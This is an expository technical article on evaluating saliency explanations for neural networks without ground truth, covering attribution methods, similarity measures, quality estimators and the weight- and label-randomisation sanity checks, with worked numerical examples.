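# Evaluating explanation quality without ground truth: randomisation sanity checks and the meta-evaluation of quality estimators

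## Saliency explanations and the missing ground truth

A saliency explanation, also called an attribution map, gives each feature of an input a score meant to show how much that feature mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. For an image, the features are usually pixels, and the scores appear as a heatmap over the picture. Researchers use these maps to debug neural networks, to look for bias in what a network has learned, and to give doctors and other users some reason for an output. Researchers can check a classifier's predictions against the labels in a test set, but saliency maps are hard to check because a correct map to compare them with, called the ground truth explanation, is almost never available. Much of the work on evaluating explanations tries to do so without this ground truth.

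Some notation helps, and Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, supply a convenient one. A trained classifier $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns a predicted class $\hat{y}$. An explanation method $\Phi$ takes the input, the classifier and the class, and returns a map with one score per feature:

$$\Phi(x, f, \hat{y}) = \hat{e}$$

Write $f_c(x)$ for the score that the network computes for class $c$ before it picks the class with the highest one.

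Suppose an image has four pixels, $x = (0,\ 1,\ 0.5,\ 1)$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A simple classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. With weights $(4,\ 3,\ -2,\ -1)$, the class score is $0 + 3 - 1 - 1 = 1$. If the saliency map consists of the weights, pixel 1 matters most, because brightening it slightly would move the score more than the same change to any other pixel. If the map consists of what each pixel added to the total, $(0,\ 3,\ -1,\ -1)$, pixel 2 matters most, and pixel 1 gets zero because it is black. Both maps describe the arithmetic accurately, so even a four-pixel model with no hidden workings has two reasonable explanations that disagree about which pixel matters most.

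### The explanation methods

The gradient map is the map made of weights. Near any given image, a deep network's class score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights are the derivatives $\partial f_c / \partial x$. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the absolute values of these derivatives to explain image classifiers.

Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's own value gives input × gradient, $x \odot \partial f_c / \partial x$, which is the map of contributions in the four-pixel case. It tends to produce sharper pictures, though Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. They also note that if the software encodes black as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball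 correctly.

Integrated gradients is a response to a different fault. A pixel may have mattered a great deal and still have a derivative of zero, because the score has levelled off. The example that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, work through has a single input and the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving the input from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Their method picks a baseline input $\bar{x}$, typically an all-black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

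$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over half the path and 0 over the rest, so its average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the network's output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. For the four-pixel classifier with a black baseline, integrated gradients and input × gradient give identical scores.

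SmoothGrad averages the maps of $N$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\Phi_{\mathrm{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over noisy copies of an image because the derivatives can change sharply between two images that a person could not tell apart. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's brightness range worked well, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged these results by eye because they had no better measure.

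Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation. An ordinary gradient passes backwards only through the ReLUs that were active for the input. Guided backpropagation also sets to zero any negative gradient that arrives at those ReLUs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) that the method therefore cannot show that a feature counted against a class.

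The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids $A_k$, each showing where in the image some learned pattern occurs. GradCAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\omega_k$, and its map is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \omega_k A_k)$. Guided GradCAM multiplies this coarse map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses preset rules to redistribute the class score backwards, one layer at a time, to the pixels. Different rules give different maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues report in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that one common choice, the ε rule, is equivalent to input × gradient for networks that use only ReLUs and have no bias terms.

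### Why there is no correct map

The obvious substitute for a correct map is a human annotation, such as a box drawn around the object. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, so they turned their maps into boxes and entered the 2013 localisation contest of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Although their network was trained without boxes, it located objects with an error of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. This is decent evidence that gradient maps tend to land on objects, but much weaker evidence that the maps are correct, because a box marks where the object is, and the network may have used something else.

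Ribeiro and colleagues reported a well-known classifier, also described by Wang and colleagues, that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If this classifier labels a photograph "wolf" because of the snow, an accurate map highlights the snow and leaves the animal blank. The map looks wrong, and its overlap with a box around the animal is close to zero. A faulty method that outlines whatever animal is in the picture, regardless of the network, would produce a map that looks excellent and fits the box. A network can also be right to use context. Sundararajan and colleagues show a butterfly whose map also highlights the leaf it sits on, and a leaf is fair evidence for a butterfly.

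*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a more recent case in which saliency maps helped expose face classifiers that relied on neckties. Neckties correlate strongly with gender in the training photographs, and the classifiers also regularly labelled people in neckties as not smiling. The maps are not the only persuasive evidence here, since the errors can be counted without them. Most strange-looking maps come without such independent evidence.

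Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, describe four situations. A plausible map may come from a sound method applied to a sound model, or from a bad method that hides a model's flaw. An odd map may come from a good method applied to a flawed model, or from a bad method applied to a sound one. A viewer who judges by the map's appearance reaches the right verdict in only one of these four situations.

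Asking more people does not help much. Stefanowski also describes a survey in which 148 people picked the best explanation of a network's animal classifications without being told which method produced each one. One method scored 1,045 points, against 763 and 643 for the other two. But for some animals, the choices correlated with the anatomical features that respondents had said ought to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. Respondents seem to have favoured, at least in part, explanations that matched their own expectations. Their choices are therefore a poor guide to what the network computed, though they may be a good guide to which explanations people like.

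Another difficulty does not depend on human viewers. A map of an image with $d$ pixels contains $d$ unknown scores, but there is only one prediction to explain. Wang and colleagues observe that infinitely many maps fit, and that "importance" has no rigorous definition that would choose among them. Hedström and colleagues hold that only perfect knowledge of the model would yield true explanation labels, and that even planted or expert-marked features in a dataset may not match what a network uses. Even perfect knowledge is probably not enough. We know the four-pixel classifier perfectly, but we still have to decide whether "mattered" means sensitivity or contribution before we can call either map correct.

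### Measuring how alike two maps are

Without a correct map, a tester can still compare two maps, for instance from before and after a change to the network, but the comparison requires a similarity measure.

Spearman rank correlation replaces the scores in each map with their ranks and measures how well the ranks agree. It is 1 when both maps put the pixels in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. With $n$ pixels, no ties, and $d_i$ as the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks,

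$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

This example uses the gradient maps of the four-pixel classifier and of a second classifier with weights $(4,\ -3,\ 2,\ -1)$. Rank 4 is the highest.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map A | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Map B | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Signed ranks, A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Signed ranks, B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
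| Ranks of absolute values, A and B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The signed ranks differ by 0, 2, −2 and 0, so the squares add up to 8 and $\rho = 1 - 48/60 = 0.2$. Taking absolute values makes the maps identical, so $\rho = 1$, even though the classifiers treat pixels 2 and 3 in opposite ways.

Dropping the sign of the gradient can be reasonable. Smilkov and colleagues explain that a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign, so in photographs the sign may depend more on the lighting than on the class. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard dataset, a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the class. A reported rank correlation is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was computed with or without the sign.

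The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes account of where the pixels are, which Spearman correlation ignores. A small window slides over both maps, and at each position the computer compares the two patches $a$ and $b$ for average brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + k_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + k_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + k_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + k_2)}$$

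Here $\mu$ is a patch's mean, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The score is the average over all positions, and it equals 1 for identical maps.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise to see what these measures give for unrelated images. The average was −0.0005 for signed Spearman correlation, 0.0003 for absolute Spearman correlation and 0.0003 for SSIM. A clearly positive value therefore means that two maps share something, but for two maps of the same photograph, that may be the photograph's outlines, regardless of what the network has learned.

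### Quality estimators

A quality estimator $\Psi$ reduces an explanation to one number, $\Psi(\Phi, x, f, \hat{y}) = \hat{q}$, which should indicate how far the explanation has some desirable property. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Quantus*, a paper on a software toolkit for such estimators, sort them into six families:

- Faithfulness: do changes to the features with high scores affect the model's output more strongly?
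- Robustness: does the map stay stable when the input changes slightly and the output hardly at all?
- Localisation: do the high scores fall inside a region of interest, such as a box around the object?
- Randomisation: does the map deteriorate as someone randomises the training labels or the model's weights?
- Complexity: is the map concise, with only a few features carrying the explanation?
- Axiomatic: does the method satisfy a stated mathematical property, such as completeness?

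The grouping is still in use, for example in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation in models that combine several kinds of data. But it is a convention, and Dembinsky and colleagues used a different scheme when they gathered 362 publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups.

A useless map can do well in several of these families. For example, one that always marks the same single pixel is perfectly robust and as concise as possible. Localisation again compares the map with a box drawn by a person, so it has the same problem as in the snow example. Faithfulness is closest to what most users want, but researchers usually measure it by altering pixels and observing the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data. The model's score may then drop because the image is strange, whether or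 not the map was right.

Randomisation needs neither a bounding box nor a correct map. Adebayo and colleagues compare saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture. The edge detector uses no network and no training data, yet its output strikingly resembles some of the maps. If a map would look the same after randomisation destroyed the network's learning, it cannot be explaining that learning. This leaves open how much more randomisation can show about an explanation. It also leaves open what anyone can show about an estimator, since estimators of the same property frequently rank explanation methods differently.

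## Randomising the model's weights

A neural network's weights hold what it has learned from its training data. Replacing them with random numbers erases that learning but keeps the architecture, so the network still turns an image into class scores, and an explanation method can still produce an explanation map for its output. Adebayo and colleagues based the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) on this fact.

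The tester computes the map of the trained network $f$ for some image, reinitialises weights to get a randomised network $\tilde{f}$, and computes the map again for the same image and class. A similarity measure $s$ then compares the two:

$$s\big(\Phi(x, f, \hat{y}),\ \Phi(x, \tilde{f}, \hat{y})\big)$$

If the map depends on what the network learned, the similarity should fall. The tester can choose how much of the network to destroy:

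- Full randomisation replaces all the weights at once.
- Cascading randomisation, also called top-down, begins at the output layer and works towards the input. The damage accumulates, and the tester computes a new map after each step. The final step is the same as full randomisation.
- Single-layer randomisation replaces the weights of one layer and leaves all the others trained, to find out which layers the map depends on.

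### What a failure rules out

The test draws its force from a short argument. For debugging, it goes like this:

1. To find out why a network makes mistakes, a developer needs information about what the network learned, and that information is in the weights.
2. If a method gives almost the same map for trained weights and for random ones, its map contains almost no information about what the network learned.
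3. The map therefore cannot help to debug the network, and the developer should reject the method for this purpose.

Adebayo and colleagues state the general version in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or data that don't affect a method's output. Every method has some, and an invariance disqualifies a method only from tasks that depend on what it is invariant to. They allow, for instance, that a map that doesn't depend on the weights could still reflect the network's architecture, and could help someone who only needs to know about the architecture.

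The second premise needs the most scrutiny because it assumes that the trained and random networks should have different maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the tasks in the original experiments confound the test on this point. There is also no agreed threshold above which two maps are too similar. Adebayo and colleagues set none, and judged the results by looking at curves and pictures.

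Even if both premises hold, they don't support a method that passes. A method that ignores the network and the image and returns new random noise each time would get a nearly perfect result, since Adebayo and colleagues found that two such maps have a similarity of about zero by both Spearman correlation and SSIM.

A less absurd example is a method that computes the size of each derivative and then reverses the ranking, giving the highest score to the pixel with the least influence. Its maps rank pixels by sensitivity in exactly the wrong order. But reversing both rankings leaves the rank correlation between them unchanged, so this method would get the same result as the gradient at every step of the test. A map only has to depend on the weights in some way to pass.

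### What happened to the maps

The main experiment used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose top five predictions included the correct label for 93.9 per cent of test images. Adebayo and colleagues randomised it in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output end. In each block they redrew the filter weights, the biases and the batch-normalisation variables (which rescale the signals between layers) from a truncated normal distribution. Drawing them from a uniform distribution gave the same results. They also tested a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, each on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They compared the two maps using Spearman correlation, SSIM and a measure that correlates summaries of the edge directions in each cell of 16 by 16 pixels.

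Adebayo and colleagues list two methods as passing, gradient maps and GradCAM. The gradient maps changed substantially, and by the paper's account the GradCAM maps did too. The GradCAM result is less clear, because on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed among the highest of all the methods, close to those of the two methods that failed. GradCAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep SSIM high even when the highlighted region moves. Someone who had used only SSIM would probably have failed GradCAM.

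Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed this test. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the two methods' maps did not change on any network, however many layers they randomised. One of their examples is an X-ray of a child's hand, from a challenge to predict the patient's age from the bones. For this image, the guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a network with completely random weights are virtually indistinguishable.

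Part of this result came from a bug in the original code, confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), that kept the maps of both methods identical when the randomisation reached the early layers. The X-ray comparison involves a fully random network, so the bug may have affected it too. Sixt and colleagues repeated the cascade with their own code on VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier with three fully connected layers at the top. The guided backpropagation map still did not change when they randomised the last layer, and they found it to be independent of the later layers generally. Guided backpropagation therefore still fails the test, but the original paper's claim of "no change regardless of model degradation" is too strong.

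The results for input × gradient and integrated gradients depended on the similarity measure. With Inception v3 and a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible in both methods' maps after several blocks had been randomised, so a person could easily mistake the map of a randomised network for that of a working one. Absolute Spearman correlation, SSIM and the edge-direction measure all reflected this resemblance, but signed Spearman correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

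### A linear model with numbers

A linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x$ is simple enough to show where this split comes from. Let the image have four pixels, and let random weights $v$ replace the trained weights $w$:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image $x$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient map, trained ($w$) | 4 | −2 | 3 | 5 |
| Gradient map, random ($v$) | −1 | 5 | −4 | 3 |
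| Input × gradient, trained | 0 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Input × gradient, random | 0 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The gradient map is the list of weights, so new weights give a new map. The rank correlation between the two gradient maps is −0.2 when signs are kept and −0.8 when they are ignored. With only four pixels, these values are mostly due to chance, and for a large image both would be close to zero. SmoothGrad gives the same maps here because a linear function has the same gradient at every noisy copy of the image.

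For input × gradient, the signed correlation is 0.2, but the absolute correlation is 1. When signs are ignored, both maps rank the pixels in order of brightness, from pixel 1 up to pixel 4. With other random weights, the absolute correlation would usually be lower but would still tend to be positive, because both maps multiply the gradient by the same image.

Integrated gradients behaves identically. The gradient of $f$ is $w$ at every point on the path from the baseline $\bar{x}$ to the image, and the average of a constant is that constant:

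$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 w\, d\alpha = (x - \bar{x}) \odot w$$

Adebayo and colleagues print a different result, $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w/2$, because their integral contains $w\alpha$ where it should contain $w$. Differentiating $f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))$ with respect to $x$ produces a factor of $\alpha$ by the chain rule, but the definition uses the gradient of $f$ evaluated at a point on the path, which has no such factor. The completeness property, which Sundararajan and colleagues proved, requires the scores to add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$. With a black baseline, this difference is 6.1 for the trained classifier. The correct scores are 0, −0.4, 1.5 and 5, which add up to 6.1, while the halved scores add up to 3.05. The error does not affect the test, because halving every score changes neither the ranks nor the look of the map after normalisation.

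The image dominates even more on MNIST. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) quantified this in *A Note About*, a reply to an earlier workshop version of the experiments. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical digit are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients must give all of them a score of zero, whatever the network. These shared zeros inflate the absolute rank correlation. Two unrelated positive maps with zeros at the same half of their pixels already correlate at more than 0.8. The values near 1 on MNIST therefore follow from the choice of baseline.

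When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply after randomisation of the output layer and then levelled off around 0.4. They also multiplied the same digits by pairs of random vectors, with no network involved at all, and got an average of 0.424. So this plateau needs no surviving trace of the trained network to explain it. With signs kept, the correlation went to zero even when they included the black pixels. (Whether a tester should keep the signs is a separate dispute.)

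### Why convolution produces edges

The linear model cannot explain why gradient maps of random networks so often look like line drawings, because its gradient map under random weights is pure static. Adebayo and colleagues found the effect in a network with a single convolutional layer. It slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds everything up:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

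Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. Away from the border, the derivative for a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

The derivative depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are active; the pixel's brightness does not appear in this formula. Across a uniform region, the ReLUs are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same derivative. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs may change, and the derivative changes with it.

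A one-dimensional version shows the arithmetic. Let a row of pixels have brightness 1 on the left and 5 on the right, and let the filter compute twice the left neighbour, plus the pixel itself, minus twice the right neighbour. In either uniform part the result is positive (1 on the left, 5 on the right), the ReLUs are active, and the derivative is $2 + 1 - 2 = 1$. At the last dark pixel the filter gives $2 + 1 - 10 = -7$, and at the first bright pixel $2 + 5 - 10 = -3$, so those two ReLUs switch off. Along the row, the derivatives are then

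$$1,\ 1,\ -1,\ -2,\ 2,\ 3,\ 1,\ 1$$

with the jump in brightness falling in the middle. The bright and dark regions have become the same, and only the boundary stands out. Nobody trained this filter. Not every filter would do it, since one with three positive weights would never switch off on this row and would give a flat map, but random filters usually have mixed signs. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that "perhaps" something similar happens in networks with many convolutional layers, which they did not prove.

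"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compares saliency maps with the output of an edge detector. The edges in a saliency map may come from the photograph and the convolutional architecture, though a viewer who expects the bird in a photograph to matter will tend to read them as evidence that the network recognised it by its outline. Resembling an edge detector's output is not enough to show that a method is wrong, because a network that did rely on outlines would have an accurate map full of edges. The randomisation results help distinguish these cases, because the maps most similar to the edge detector's output by SSIM, those of guided backpropagation and its variants, also changed least when the weights were randomised.

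### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that the crisp pictures from guided backpropagation come from the input image, which the method partly reconstructs. This would explain how the pictures can be crisp even if they largely fail to reflect the model's weights.

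Their proof concerns a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, all with random Gaussian weights. Take one patch $y$ of the image, written as a vector. A filter is active on this patch only if its inner product with $y$ is positive, which means that it points to the same side as the patch. The inactive filters drop out of the backward pass. Guided backpropagation also drops every active filter that receives a negative signal from the layer above, so what remains is a sum of filters on the patch's side, all with positive coefficients. Since the filters are random, their sideways components cancel in the sum and their components along $y$ add up. If $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights, the average active part of a filter is

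$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{w}] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

which is the patch again, up to scale. Putting the patches back in their places gives approximately the original picture, whichever class the tester asks about. The ordinary gradient uses the same active filters, but their coefficients are as often negative as positive, so the patch cancels out too and only noise remains.

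The approximation needs many filters relative to the size of a patch. For patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. Convolutional networks can meet this requirement because each filter covers only a small patch. A fully connected network has to reconstruct the whole image at once, and it failed to do so in their experiments. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a reduced image, its result was worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. This is good support for the theory, which predicts both that guided backpropagation gives clear pictures in random networks and where it should stop doing so.

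The theorem does not apply directly to trained weights, because they are not random. In a trained VGG-16, the first layer's filters mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out. Later convolutional layers remove more of the background. This leaves a partial recovery of the image, which looks very much like attention to the object.

Nie and colleagues separated the layers' effects by randomising one layer at a time. Randomising the first convolutional layer made the map blurry. Randomising a middle one left the map sharp but let much of the background back in, and randomising a late one left it clean. When all the convolutional layers were trained, randomising the fully connected layers made hardly any difference. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided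 backpropagation map barely changed.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the method is "doing nothing but (partial) image recovery". This seems right for the choice of class but a bit too sweeping for the network as a whole. The trained convolutional layers determine which patches are recovered, so a person studying those layers might learn something from the map.

### Rules that lose the class on the way back

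Several other methods also replace the gradient with a rule of their own on the backward pass, and Sixt and colleagues found that most of them share the same defect for a different reason. Their theorem concerns the $z^+$ rule, which Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use. Under this rule, a neuron $j$ passes its relevance $r_j$ down to the neurons below it in proportion to their positive contributions:

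$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{[w_{ij}h_i]^+}{\sum_k [w_{kj}h_k]^+}\, r_j$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, and $[\cdot]^+$ sets negative values to zero. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries.

Repeated multiplication by such matrices pulls different starting points together. As a small example, let every layer have two neurons and the same matrix, with columns $(0.7,\ 0.3)$ and $(0.4,\ 0.6)$. Start once with all the relevance on the "cat" output and once with all of it on the "dog" output:

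| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 10 | (0.571, 0.429) | (0.571, 0.429) |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 30 per cent of its previous size, and after ten layers the explanations of "cat" and "dog" agree to three decimals. Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix, which turns any vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. After that, the layers above can only rescale the map, and normalisation removes the scale. Negative entries can prevent this convergence. For instance, a matrix with columns $(1,\ 1)$ and $(-1,\ 1)$ keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular, however often one applies it.

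The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles. Fully connected layers satisfy this, but in convolutional layers distant positions do not overlap, and convergence is slower or only local. Real networks also have a finite number of layers, so how far the convergence gets has to be measured.

To measure it, Sixt and colleagues started two random relevance vectors at a late layer, sent both backwards and recorded the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They used 200 images, with five random vectors for each. For nearly all the modified rules, the similarity reached at least 0.99. In a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, for example, the $z^+$ rule gives almost the same map for the cat as for the dog. Across their ImageNet images, the converging methods gave nearly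 identical maps for the correct class and a random one, with an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. The randomisation test split the methods into the same two groups.

The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, whose extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear, so it is no longer a product of fixed matrices. For this case, Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues. The LRP rule that is equivalent to input × gradient does not converge, since it keeps negative values. Of the modified rules that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT did not converge. It propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is fairly direct evidence that the negative values prevent convergence.

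They also found that a method may only appear to pass. Some practitioners combine two LRP rules, using the non-converging one for the fully connected layers and a converging one for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the resulting maps do change under randomisation, but the fully connected layers could only make whole regions stronger or weaker, not change which details the map picked out within a region.

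Sixt and colleagues do not think the defect matters for every use. They mention work that applied the $z^+$ rule to brain scans to find signs of Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features may be enough for prediction and there is no second object to confuse the disease with. This fits the task-by-task form of the rejection argument, but the maps would show what the early layers respond to and could not confirm that the diagnosis depended on it.

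*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) explains both families of methods in the same way. It shows that guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule can both be written as filters that discard some of the negative terms during the backward pass, and that this brings the resulting map closer to the input image. The same thing happens with random weights, as long as they favour no particular direction. In VGG-16, the maps aligned more closely with the image when the weights were random than when they were trained.

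Their theory predicts that other kinds of damage should change the maps, and Zheng and colleagues tested this by deleting weights instead of randomising them. They kept only 0.25 per cent of the input neurons in a fully connected layer, and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against the convergence account, on which no change to the top layers should matter. That conclusion may be premature, because matrices made mostly of zeros tend to have columns at right angles, a case the theorem excludes. The experiment does show that the maps depend on the weights in some sense, since deleting most of a layer changes them. But this is little help to a developer who wants to know what a network has learned, because the maps still look much the same whether the layer is trained or random.

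## Randomising the training labels

A network with random weights has learned nothing at all. Comparing its maps with those of a trained network shows whether a method depends on learning of some kind, but not whether it depends on what the network learned about the labels. Adebayo and colleagues propose a second test for this, the data randomisation test:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training set, so that a picture of a 3 may now carry the label 7.
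2. Train a new network of the same architecture on the shuffled set until it gets more than 95 per cent of the training labels right.
3. Compute maps of the same test images from this network and from one trained on the true labels, and compare them.

The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so the new network can only memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on test images. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks can fit completely random labels with the same training settings as for true ones. The random labels stay the same on every pass through the data, so the network gets many chances to learn them.

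Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. Suppose someone assigned the diagnoses to the scans at random, retrained the network and got the same explanations as before. Those explanations could not have revealed anything about the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

A linear classifier with four pixels shows what the shuffling changes. It should output 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. The shuffle happens to swap the labels of images B and C:

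| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | True label | Shuffled label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the weights 1, 0, 0 on the first three pixels reproduce all the true labels, and only 0, 1, 0 reproduce all the shuffled ones. Both classifiers were trained on the same pictures, with the same number labelled as cats, and both fit their labels perfectly. Their gradient maps differ because pixel 1 predicts the true label and pixel 2 predicts the shuffled one.

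Pixel 4 is black in every image. Its weight never affects the output during training, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. The two gradient maps will usually differ there as well, because of the starting values rather than the labels. The same would happen with two networks trained on the true labels from different random starts. Before attributing a change to the labels, a tester should therefore check that it is larger than the change between two such networks.

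Weight randomisation compares a network that works with one that does not. Label randomisation compares two networks that have both learned their training sets, but with different relations between picture and label. The labels can affect a map only through the weights, so a method that ignored the weights completely would fail both tests. But a method can depend on the weights without depending on the labels. For instance, randomising the first layer would change a map of how strongly that layer responds to each part of the image, but randomising the labels might hardly change the map if first layers learn much the same filters either way.

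### What happened on MNIST and Fashion MNIST

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on their small convolutional and fully connected networks. Gradient maps changed substantially, with and without SmoothGrad. GradCAM maps also changed and became more disconnected.

Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly, so its failure here is less clear than under weight randomisation. But for a handwritten 0, the map from the memorising network still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and someone who saw only this map would probably find it plausible. Adebayo and colleagues state in their abstract that some methods are independent of the process that generated the data, which is a stronger claim than this result supports for guided backpropagation.

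Randomising the labels mainly changed the signs of the scores from integrated gradients and input × gradient. The shape of the digit remained clearly visible, and the effect was similar for the items of clothing in Fashion MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake such a map for one from a properly trained network.

Signed rank correlation registers the changed signs, while a person looking at the map mostly sees the unchanged shape. Absolute correlation misses the signs as well, and the shared black background of MNIST inflates it. If a share $z$ of the pixels has a score of zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated in both size and sign, the signed correlation is about 0, but the absolute correlation is about

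$$\rho_{\mathrm{abs}} = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

With four fifths of the pixels black, this gives 0.98.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the digit visible in integrated gradients maps to the method's last step, which multiplies by the distance from the baseline. They trained a network on shuffled MNIST labels and computed its maps with and without this step. The digit still showed when the step was included, but the maps computed without it looked random and had almost no trace of the digit.

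They also shuffled the labels for BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The scores of individual words then looked quite different, but two quality estimators hardly changed: infidelity, which checks whether the scores account for changes in the model's output, and max-sensitivity, which checks how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. These results are compatible because scores can describe a memorising network just as accurately as one that learned something useful.

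Guided backpropagation passed in one experiment. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) trained one network to find rubbish in sonar images and another on random class labels and bounding boxes with added noise. They tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, and concluded that all four passed.

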